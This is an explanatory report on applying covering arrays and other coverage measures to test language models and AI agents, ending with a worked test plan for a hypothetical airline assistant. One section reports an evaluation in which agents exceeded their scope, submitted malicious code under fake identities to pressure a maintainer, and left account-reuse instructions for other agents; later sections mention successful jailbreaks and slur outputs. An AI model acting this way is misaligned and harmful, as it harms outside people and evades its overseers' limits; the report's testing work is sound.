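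Such a rule can control a payment, but much of the harm a malicious operator wants to cause is done through text, like the friendly questions about a user's private life. The provider can filter every reply and prevent the operator from turning the filter off. But the filter has to judge free text, so it will also fail some of the time, and the operator can search for replies that get past it.

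## What have covering arrays found when applied to language models?

The hardware Trojan study compared covering arrays with equally large sets of random tests, and trials on language models need the same comparison. A model that fails often will fail some tests in any set, so a trial can't show that coverage helps unless the covering array finds more failures than an equally large set of random tests. Of the four main trials since 2023, only the latest made that comparison.

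### Synonyms and medical questions

In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing*, Garn, Kampel and Leithner (2023) treated the words of a yes/no question as factors and their synonyms as the values. They used a pairwise array to generate reworded questions, so that any two synonyms for different words appeared together in at least one question. The original questions came from BoolQ, a public benchmark, and the models were T5 and LLaMA, both now long outdated. An answer counted as correct if it matched the benchmark's answer to the original question. According to *Using Combinatorial Testing for Prompt Engineering of LLMs in Medicine* (Perko, Nica and Wotawa, 2024), accuracy on the reworded questions was roughly the same as on the originals.

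This way of judging answers assumes that synonyms preserve the meaning. Replacing "green" with "emerald" in "He is a green hand" would change the meaning, and the tester would blame the model for a fault in the test. Accuracy can also stay stable while some answers become correct and others become incorrect, as happened when Hua and colleagues compared prompt templates.

The same three researchers later built a tool that measures consistency directly (Leithner, Kampel and Garn, 2025). Its example dataset, *KomMKonLLM* (2025), covers 27 questions and six open models. It uses pairwise arrays to reword the questions, with up to three synonyms per word, and records how often a reworded question gets the same answer as the original. The project's final report (netidee, 2025) argues that manual or random selection could easily overlook inconsistencies that the arrays reveal. But the dataset contains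 only tests from the arrays, so it can't show whether random substitutions would have found fewer inconsistencies.

Perko and colleagues used a covering array to vary a request for a diagnosis. The prompts differed in how they introduced the symptoms (four values), what kind of diagnosis they asked for (six), whether they mentioned the patient's age and gender (two), and how the answer should be written (four). These values combine into 192 possible prompts, and 24 of them cover every pair of values. Each prompt described the same patient, a woman with a breast lump and discharge. The researchers compared GPT-4o's answers with the three diagnoses that NetDoktor, a medical expert system, gave for these symptoms. Only one of the 24 prompts produced all three diagnoses.

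That prompt asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, and the scoring did not penalize extra ones. All four prompts that asked for the three most likely diagnoses matched one of NetDoktor's, while all four that asked for a differential diagnosis (a list of possible explanations) matched two. The kind of diagnosis requested accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in the published scores. Six prompts, one for each kind, could have revealed much of this without an array. The trial had no random comparison and only one patient, and it measured agreement with another program, not medical correctness.

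### The order of the answers

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) rearranged the options in multiple-choice questions using a sequence covering array, which covers orders instead of values. At strength 3, any three options appear in each of their six possible orders in at least one test, though the fourth option may come between them. Four options form four groups of three, so there are 24 orders to cover. Each arrangement covers four of them, so at least six arrangements are needed. The array has exactly six: ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA and DACB.

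The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, questions from eight subjects of MMLU in the original order and in these six new orders. A question failed if any new order changed the model's answer, whether or not the original answer was right. The failure rate ranged from 21 per cent in marketing to 98 per cent in algebra.

On four subjects, the researchers also ran all 24 orders. The six orders produced 78, 88, 90 and 100 per cent as many failed questions as the full set. The researchers didn't try six random orders, but these might have done about as well. If an answer changes under six of the 23 new orders, six chosen at random from the 23 have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Many failures were at least this easy to find. In business ethics, 39 of the 63 questions that failed did so under three or more of the six orders.

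Some failures may also have had nothing to do with order, since the model did not always give the same answer to the same arrangement. If it gave an unusual answer in 5 per cent of runs, 30 per cent of questions would show at least one such answer over seven runs, and 71 per cent over 24. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore suggest studying arrays that include each combination several times.

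The seven arrangements that GPT-3.5 Turbo received cover every three-way order of the options, but they were not designed to put every option in every position. Option C is never second, and options A and D are never third. These gaps could matter because earlier studies cited in the paper found that models prefer certain positions. Four arrangements (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC) would put every option in every position, but they contain only half of the 24 three-way orders. The tester has to decide whether relative order or position is more likely to affect the model.

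### Every combination of image and text changes

A complete set of tests shows what a smaller set misses. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides one for models that answer questions about images. It applies five kinds of change to the image (blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast) and five to the question (typing errors, neighbouring keys, characters confused as in scanned text, spacing and punctuation, and capital letters), each at four strengths. This gives 20 altered images and 20 altered questions for each original, which can be combined in 400 ways. Adding the original and the 40 single changes makes 441 tests per question.

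The researchers ran all 441 tests for 1,500 questions on four open models and collected 2.6 million answers. The models always chose the most likely next token. To pass, an answer had to agree with a reference answer and follow the instruction to be short and direct. A simple program recognized exact matches, and a small language model, Qwen3 4B, judged the rest.

In one case, Qwen2.5-VL still gave the correct answer, "Black", with either a mild blur or a few confused characters, but answered "Brown" with both. To find out how common such failures are, Wan and Wang selected the questions that each model answered correctly in the original version and under all 40 single changes, then looked at the 400 combinations.

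| Model | Questions passing all single changes | Combined tests failed | Questions failing at least one combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.05% | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 550 | 0.30% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 540 | 0.51% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 658 | 0.42% | 26% |

The two right-hand columns differ so much because each question was tested 400 times. Qwen2.5-VL's 1,111 failures occurred on 155 questions, about seven per question, and the other 385 questions had none. Averaged over all tests, the model would look almost perfectly robust, even though more than a quarter of the questions were vulnerable to at least one combination.

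Chance and wrong judgements explain little of this. When Wan and Wang reran every combined failure of the two Qwen models, about 90 per cent failed again, while fewer than 1 per cent of comparable tests that had passed failed on the rerun. They also reviewed 71 failures, each the only one recorded for its question, and considered 57 valid, so some of the affected questions are doubtful but most are not.

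Testing only the strongest changes misses some failures. This approach runs one test for each of the 25 pairings of an image change with a text change, with both at full strength. Of the questions that passed all 25 tests, 14.1 per cent failed at least one other test for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4 per cent for Qwen3-VL. With 100 tests, in which the two changes always had equal strength, the figures were 8.1 and 7.1 per cent. This is partly because the researchers generated each strength separately. A strong typing error may alter a different word from a weak one, so a full-strength test doesn't include the weaker changes.

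### What does "two-way coverage" guarantee?

Wan and Wang point out that the choice of factors determines what two-way coverage means. Their 400 combinations allow at least two descriptions:

- **Two factors.** The altered image is one factor with 20 values, and the altered question is another. Covering every pair of values takes all 20 × 20 = 400 tests, and a failure such as "Brown" has a two-way trigger.
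- **Four factors.** The kind of image change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength are separate factors with five, four, five and four values. Covering every pair takes only 25 tests, but the same failure may now need all four values.

Both descriptions are correct, and a report could truthfully state "100 per cent two-way coverage" for either set of tests. The first set would find every failure in the library. The second tests each pairing of an image change with a text change only once, at one of 16 combinations of strength. In the "Brown" case, four of the 16 combinations of blur and confused characters fail, so if the strengths in the array are chosen at random, the array has a one in four chance of including a failing combination.

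A tester can therefore reduce the number of tests by splitting factors, but this weakens the guarantee. Under the four-factor description, an array of strength 3 needs at least 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 tests, and one of strength 4 needs all 400. Similarly, if each complete wording of the airline's refund rule is one value, a pairwise array combines every wording with every other setting. If the tester splits the rule into a verb, a strength and a position, the array is smaller, but it may never combine some complete wordings with the instruction to reassure customers.

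### Which 25 tests find the most failures?

Wan and Wang built 64 pairwise arrays of 25 tests from the four factors and compared them with three alternatives. Random testing drew from all the combined tests. Strongest-first testing started with the highest strengths. The third alternative ranked the 400 combinations by how often they had made the other three models fail on different images. The table shows how many of the vulnerable questions each method found with 25 tests per question.

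| Model | Random | Pairwise array (average of 64) | Strongest first | Ranking from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

The arrays found 6 to 15 points more than random tests, but coverage may not be the reason. Weak text changes often leave a short question unchanged, so the combined test repeats a test of the image alone. The published counts imply that roughly 45 per cent of the combined tests were useless for such reasons. Wan and Wang skipped repeats and filled the gaps from the strongest-first list. On average, about eleven of the 25 tests credited to an array must therefore have come from that list, and that list alone does much better than random testing. A fair test of coverage would have filled the gaps with random tests.

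Even with this help, the average array found 9 to 13 points fewer vulnerable questions than strongest-first testing. Strongest-first testing also beat the best of the 64 arrays for every model, though by less than one point for Qwen3-VL. The results imply that about 16 per cent of the questions that passed an average array for Qwen2.5-VL, and about 13 per cent for Qwen3-VL, still failed under combinations the array did not include.

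Strongest-first testing works because blur and typing errors come in degrees, and more of them usually does more harm. A covering array doesn't use this order, since "strength 1" and "strength 4" are only labels in it. Most instructions in a system prompt have no such order. Nobody knows in advance whether "Be polite" or "Keep answers short" is more likely to lead the model to promise a refund, so an operator could rarely use strongest-first testing, even though it beat covering arrays here.

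The ranking from other models doesn't need such an order, but it does need earlier test results from those models. Collecting them would take 327,000 to 420,000 calls, so the ranking is worth using only if the tester already has them. The gain over strongest-first testing was clear for the two Qwen models, less certain for LLaVA and within the margin of error for BLIP-2. All four models were also tested with the same kinds of change, and a ranking can't include a kind that nobody has tried.

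The arrays' misses are evidence about the size of triggers, because if a pairwise array misses a vulnerable question, no pair of values is enough to make that question fail. The average array missed between 43 and 49 per cent of the vulnerable questions, depending on the model, so at least that share had only triggers of three or four values. Changes that sometimes left the question unaltered contribute to this share, because "blur with typing errors" can't always cause a failure if the typing errors are sometimes absent. The shares aren't comparable with the interaction rule's figures for ordinary software, because Wan and Wang had already removed every question that failed after a change to the image or the text alone.

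The complete library is also useful when a new model replaces an old one. Qwen2.5-VL passed all 441 tests on 385 questions. Qwen3-VL, which is newer and more accurate overall, failed at least one test on 78 of those questions.

### Predicting larger combinations from smaller ones

A tester could also run the small combinations and predict the rest. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers, models that assign each input to a category. The system runs tests with one or two changes to the input, then trains a small statistical model on the results to predict accuracy under three or four changes. With three kinds of change at five strengths each, there are 15 tests with one change, 75 with two and 125 with all three, so predicting the largest combinations avoids 125 of the 215 tests. On four image tasks and one text task, the overall prediction error was below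 7 per cent, and the system ran the classifiers 60 to 80 per cent less often.

If the changes act independently, the predicted accuracy under all of them is the product of the accuracies under each. With 90 per cent under blur, 80 per cent under a change of brightness and 70 per cent under a change of scale, the prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4 per cent. But if every image that fails under blur also fails under the change of brightness, accuracy under both is 80 per cent instead of the predicted 72, although neither change has made the other worse. The statistical model can learn this overlap from the tests of pairs, but not an effect that appears only when three changes are combined, because none of its training data contains three.

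The predictions also describe an average over many inputs. In Wan and Wang's library, about 0.5% of the combined tests of the Qwen models failed, yet more than a quarter of the questions were vulnerable. Even an accurate average would not identify the vulnerable questions, and an error of a few percentage points would be larger than the failure rate.

### Coverage of neurons and of data

Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. For neural networks, researchers have tried measuring neuron coverage, which is how many neurons the tests activate. Wan and Wang cite DeepCT, a 2019 method that applies combinatorial testing to combinations of neuron activations. They also cite a 2020 evaluation by Harel-Canada and colleagues, which found that tests with higher neuron coverage are not necessarily better at detecting defects, so Wan and Wang judge a set of tests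 by the failures it exposes. Arif and colleagues add that neuron coverage doesn't correspond to changes that mean something to a person, such as blur or a misspelling. The 2020 evaluation doesn't settle whether covering combinations of neurons would predict defects better than covering single neurons.

NIST and Virginia Tech apply combinatorial coverage to data instead. They list the conditions that matter and count how many combinations of them appear in a dataset. A collection of driving scenes might include rain, night and cyclists, but no cyclist on a rainy night. On the project page *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES*, last updated in July 2025, NIST argues that safe autonomy requires measuring the input space to show that tests adequately cover real-world conditions. It calls existing statistical and structural measures "terribly inadequate" for many of the challenges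 and proposes combinatorial measures to fill the gap.

This kind of measurement can show that a combination is missing, so a tester knows that the results provide no direct evidence about it. The larger claim, that the measures will help make AI systems safe and reliable, needs evidence that datasets with higher coverage lead to fewer failures in use. The project page describes aims and tools but reports no such result.

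### What has nobody tested?

The trials show that covering arrays can generate tests that language models fail while running only a small fraction of the possible combinations, but not that the coverage itself finds more failures than chance. The three earlier trials didn't compare the arrays with randomly chosen tests, and *M3-Test* combined its arrays with another method. *M3-Test* does show that a model can pass a pairwise array and still fail many untested combinations, even when the whole library has only four factors.

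The four trials varied the words of a question, the phrasing of a user's request, the order of options, or an image and the question about it. None varied an operator's configuration, for example by combining instructions in a system prompt or switching tools, permissions and filters on and off. The failures were wrong, inconsistent or badly formatted answers, so the trials provide no evidence about forbidden actions such as promising a refund.

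The models tested were small, old or both. The most capable was GPT-4o, which Perko and colleagues tested on a single patient. None of the trials estimated a failure rate for each row of the array, although Chandrasekaran and colleagues recognized the need for repeated runs. Nobody compared arrays of strength 2, 3 and 4 on the same model, which would be the most direct test of whether an interaction rule holds for language models. Wan and Wang's library could already support such a comparison for image and text changes.

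## Which uses of coverage remain, and how should such a test be designed?

None of the published trials varied the structural factors, which are the settings best suited to a covering array. Because the application enforces these settings, a tester can run every small combination of them and know that each one was in force. The tester has to sample wording rather than test every combination.

The coverage counts in NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (2016) can also show gaps in past tests. The airline might find, for example, that none of last year's tests combined the refund tool with an attached image.

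### Open internet and no classifiers

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated computer networks. Each agent had to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

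Connecting the agents only to the simulated network would have made these actions impossible, regardless of the prompt. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but according to OpenAI it lacked explicit instructions on how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. That mistake can't fully explain the actions, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

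AISI reports no comparison runs with the internet closed or the classifiers on, so the incident doesn't show how much the missing classifiers contributed. AISI responded with largely structural changes, pausing its highest-risk cyber tests, tightening its control of internet access and adding real-time monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Newer models reportedly behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement.

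A tester must also check that each setting has the value written in the test plan. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) explains that the prompt said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A test plan based on the prompt would have listed these runs under "internet off". Trying to open an outside connection before each run would have revealed the mistake.

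### Eight factors in twenty rows

Suppose the airline's assistant has the eight structural factors below. Most of them control a source of varied content, and the tester still has to sample that content.

| Factor | Values | What the tester still has to sample |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Current, new | The model's random output |
| Language | English, German, French, Spanish | What customers write |
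| Tool permission | None, read bookings, read bookings and pay refunds | What the tools return |
| Memory | Off, on | Notes from earlier conversations |
| Internet | Off, on | The pages the assistant finds |
| Classifier | Off, on | Requests near the filter's threshold |
| Persona template | Five approved texts (A to E) | The rest of the system prompt |
| Modality | Text only, text and images | Which images customers attach |

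Two of these are structural only because the airline restricts them. A persona is free text, but the airline allows only five exact versions. Language is structural only if the application rejects messages in other languages, since a customer could otherwise switch to French halfway through the conversation.

The number of configurations is 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 1,920. A pairwise array needs at least 20 rows, because persona and language form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs and each row contains only one. The grid below shows that 20 rows are enough. Each cell is one configuration. Its six digits give the tool permission (0, 1 or 2), model version, memory, internet, classifier and modality, with the values of each numbered from 0 in the order they appear in the table above.

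| Persona | English | German | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 000011 | 101110 | 210101 | 011000 |
| B | 100100 | 210011 | 001010 | 111101 |
| C | 211001 | 000011 | 101100 | 210110 |
| D | 011100 | 110001 | 201010 | 000111 |
| E | 110010 | 211100 | 001011 | 100101 |

For example, the cell for persona A in English uses the current model with the classifier on, images allowed, and no tools, memory or internet. The grid contains all 207 pairs of values. AISI's combination of open internet and no classifier occurs in seven of the 20 cells, and any pairwise array of these factors would include it at least once. The airline should run those seven cells against a simulated internet.

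Larger combinations are often missing. The current model has permission to pay refunds in only one cell, persona D in French, where the internet is off, so the grid never combines the current model, the refund tool and open internet. Any 20 rows miss at least 210 of the 1,090 three-way combinations, and covering them all would take at least 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 rows.

Real systems also have combinations that can't occur and others that a test must include. If the current model didn't accept images, five of the 20 cells would be impossible and the tester would have to rebuild the grid. The tester would probably also insist on a row for the configuration that customers use today. In *SeqTG*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a program that handles both requirements. They found that two common tools, which build an array one test at a time, used about 40 per cent of their tests to cover the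 last 10 per cent of pairs. Their program lets such a tool cover the easy pairs, then uses exact optimization to choose each further test. Compact arrays matter more for language models than for ordinary software because each extra row takes hundreds of conversations to test.

### What should change from run to run?

The eight structural values stay fixed within a row. For each run, the tester draws a new request, a new paraphrase of the free-text instructions and, where the row allows them, new memory notes, web pages and images. The tester has to state the source of each. Requests might be a random sample of last year's conversations in the relevant language, and paraphrases might come from the people who write the airline's prompts.

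Reusing paraphrases weakens the test, just as repeating requests does. If one paraphrase in a hundred always makes the assistant promise a refund, a tester who runs 60 paraphrases with ten requests each has a 55 per cent chance of missing all of them. With a new paraphrase in each of 597 runs, the chance falls to 0.25 per cent.

Sampling paraphrases gives a failure rate averaged over wordings. A row's rate could be below 1 per cent even though one wording fails every time, if that wording is rare in the source of the sample. If the airline intends to use a single wording, it should test that wording and vary only the requests and other content. Sampling paraphrases makes sense when many people will write their own versions, or when the airline expects to revise the text often.

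### Why 597 clean runs per row?

The airline wants to exclude a failure rate of 1 per cent in all 20 rows, with at most a 5 per cent chance of making any false statement. It can divide the 5 per cent equally between the rows, which leaves 0.25 per cent for each. The earlier formula for clean runs then gives

n ≥ ln(0.05/20) / ln(0.99) ≈ 596.1,

so each row needs 597 clean runs, or 11,940 in all. At ten cents a conversation, that costs about $1,200. Making the same kind of statement about all 1,920 configurations would take 1,051 runs of each, about two million conversations.

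As with the 13-row array, 299 runs per row are enough if the airline will release the assistant only when every row is clean. The airline needs the division by 20 if it wants to approve rows individually, for example to keep 17 rows after the other three fail.

All 20 rows are likely to be clean only if their failure rates are far below 1 per cent. At one failure in 100,000 conversations, the chance that all 20 are clean is 89 per cent. Tolerating a failure or two per row requires more runs, and so does using a judge that misses failures. If the judge catches 90 per cent of failures, each row needs 663 clean runs.

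The runs must also be independent, which is harder to arrange when internet access or memory is turned on. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A tester therefore has to erase anything one run leaves behind before starting the next.

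### What may the airline claim?

If all 11,940 runs are clean, the airline can make this claim:

> We tested 20 configurations of these two model versions on these dates. For any two of the eight settings, every pair of values occurs in at least one configuration. In each configuration, fewer than 1 per cent of conversations fail, under the definition of failure we describe and with requests, wordings and other content from the sources we describe. With our method, at least one of these 20 claims about failure rates would be false at most 5 per cent of the time.

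The same 11,940 runs produced no failure, so the average failure rate of the 20 configurations is below about 0.025 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The test also had at least a 99.75 per cent chance of exposing a given pair of settings if that pair causes failures in at least 1 per cent of conversations whatever the other settings are. The 20 configurations don't test whether a pair's effect is that consistent.

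The runs don't support any of these claims:

- **"All 1,920 configurations fail less than 1 per cent of the time."** Nobody ran the other 1,900, and some contain three-way combinations that the grid lacks.
- **"No pair of settings is dangerous."** The refund tool and the current model occur together only with the internet off, the classifier on and persona D. Any of these could mask a failure.
- **"Our system prompt fails less than 1 per cent of the time."** The rate is an average over paraphrases, so it doesn't apply to one chosen text.
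- **"Fewer than one customer in 4,000 will be wrongly promised a refund."** The average of 0.025 per cent gives the 20 configurations equal weight, but most customers may use only two or three of them, or one that isn't in the grid.
- **"Nobody can make the assistant promise a refund."** The requests came from ordinary customers, not from people trying to cause a failure.

### Finding a cause or a worst case

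If a row fails, the airline will want to know which settings are responsible. A pairwise array is poorly suited to finding out, and a factorial experiment is better. To measure what the classifiers contribute in a test like AISI's, a tester could compare runs with the classifiers on and off, using a simulated internet with a copy of GitHub and invented maintainers. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of its runs. If classifiers halved that rate, the tester would need about 185 runs of each configuration to detect the difference, according to the earlier formula for comparing two rates.

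Adding internet access as another factor gives four configurations. Detecting an interaction between the two settings takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size, because the interaction combines all four measured rates at full weight, while an average effect gives each of them half weight.

For the airline's five on/off settings, a full factorial experiment takes 32 configurations. The tester can halve this by keeping only the 16 in which an even number of settings are on. Any values of four settings then determine the fifth, so every four-way combination appears exactly once. This makes the design balanced and a covering array of strength 4. If interactions among three or more settings are negligible, the 16 results are just enough to estimate the baseline, the five separate effects and the ten pairwise interactions. However, language, persona and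 tool permission have to stay fixed, or the tester must repeat the design for each of their values.

Adaptive search, which uses each result to help choose the next test, suits the remaining question of how badly a configuration can behave. If no test in the array fails, the airline could give a red team the structural settings to start from and let it change the wording freely. The share of the red team's attempts that succeed isn't an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, so once the team finds a bad configuration, the tester should measure that configuration's failure rate with fresh random requests.

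### Coverage of tool-call chains

Testers can also aim to cover things other than settings, such as an agent's tool calls. These have a discrete structure, so testers can list some of their combinations. With five tools, there are 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 chains of one to three calls, though many would make no sense. The arguments passed to each tool, such as a customer's name, still need sampling.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, use a language model to write such a list. Their system, SafeAudit, first proposes realistic chains of tool calls and ways each could go wrong. For example, an agent may pick the wrong record when a search returns several, act on outdated information, or fail to check whether an action worked. SafeAudit then turns each of these patterns into tests with different users and circumstances. In one such test, the airline's agent might find two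 passengers with the same name and refund the wrong one, although nobody intended any harm.

To find out what an existing benchmark leaves uncovered, the researchers extract a safety rule from each of its cases, such as a requirement to confirm the recipient before a payment. They reduce these rules to a short list and add them to the agent's system prompt one at a time. A new test counts as uncovered if the agent still behaves unsafely on it after all the rules are in place.

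The researchers generated 500 tests for each of 12 environments and ran them on three older models. The uncovered share ranged from 12.8 to 78.0 per cent for GPT-4o mini, from 5.6 to 63.2 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 10.2 to 34.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. It exceeded 20 per cent in only 19 of the 36 combinations of model and environment, although the paper's summary reports more than 20 per cent. The tests seem to reach failures that simpler methods miss, since SafeAudit found a larger uncovered share than both of its competitors in 31 of the 36 combinations.

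The uncovered share depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. On the same benchmark in the health environment, it was 69.6 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 13.4 per cent for GPT-5. A weaker model may fail to follow a rule that does cover the case. The uncovered share also rose with the number of tests and then levelled off, which could mean that the generator had stopped producing new kinds of test, not that it had found every unsafe pattern. Chen and colleagues don't claim completeness, because the number of possible unsafe interactions is unlimited. They suggest an adaptive generator that concentrates on the kinds of test that most often produce failures.

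### Coverage of safety concepts inside a model

Neuron coverage has the drawback that any unusual text can raise it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, count only activity related to safety. They run 100 harmful prompts through a model and find the 64 directions along which its activations vary most. If h(x) is the list of activations for a prompt x, μ₀ is their average over the 100 prompts and vⱼ is one of the directions, the score of the prompt on that direction is

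fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ₀).

A set of tests covers a direction if at least one prompt scores above a threshold on it. Another of the method's six measures applies to pairs of directions, of which there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016. A pair is covered if a single prompt exceeds the threshold on both directions. This is weaker than pairwise coverage in a covering array, which would also require prompts that are high on one direction and low on the other.

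The researchers compared these measures with neuron coverage on three open models with about 7 billion weights each. When they added harmless prompts to harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public safety benchmark, the average of five neuron measures rose by 21.56 per cent, while the average of their own six measures rose by only 0.76 per cent. Adding successful attacks instead raised the average of their measures by 7.7 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for the same number of ordinary harmful prompts. Their measures are therefore barely affected by irrelevant tests and somewhat sensitive to effective ones.

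Tests can reach high coverage and still miss failures. For Qwen 2.5, the original prompts covered almost 100 per cent of the pairs, yet the researchers still had successful attacks to add. The same kind of prompt set covered 45 and 48 per cent for the other two models, so full coverage may reflect a threshold that is too easy to reach in one model. The 64 directions also come from 100 example prompts, so a kind of harm that is absent from the examples may have no direction of its own. An operator who rents a model can't use the method, because it requires access to the activations.

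### Coverage of published safety claims

Developers publish system cards, documents that describe how a new model behaves and how they tested it. The safety claims in these documents give testers a finite list of claims to check. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, collected 56 claims about self-harm, violence and bias from parts of the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They judged that 29 could be tested by prompting the model. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider can't repeat.

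The researchers then looked for tests of these 29 claims among 97 relevant prompts from SORRY-Bench. Only 17 of the claims had a suitable prompt, so passing all 97 tests would provide no evidence about the other 12. Answering a harmful request would count as evidence against 11 of the 29 claims, and the prompts covered nine of those 11.

Both models refused more than 95 per cent of the original prompts. The researchers changed the prompts in seven ways, for example by paraphrasing them or naming a different ethnic group, and ran 1,836 altered versions on each model. Automatic judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but seemed to comply with the altered one. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these, which contradicted six of the nine claims. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against one ethnic group but listed them for another, and it did so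 again in four repeat runs. The researchers counted this against a statement that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". That statement came from a report on one question-answering test, so a developer could object that the researchers read it too broadly.

For the three claims without a confirmed failure, Moshood and colleagues report "no counterexample observed" rather than calling them verified. People reviewed only the cases the judges flagged, and the judges may have missed some failures. The researchers also tested each model in only one configuration, without a system prompt, and an operator's instructions or tools could change the results.

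The airline can write down claims such as "the assistant never promises a refund" and "the assistant never reveals another passenger's booking", and check that every row of the grid includes requests that test each one. It should also have people read every failure that involves a paraphrase. In a sample of 150 altered prompts, 89 per cent kept the harmful intent of the original, but among the 312 flagged cases only 28 per cent clearly did. Similarly, a paraphrase that seems to make the assistant break the refund rule is more likely than a typical one to have changed the rule's meaning.
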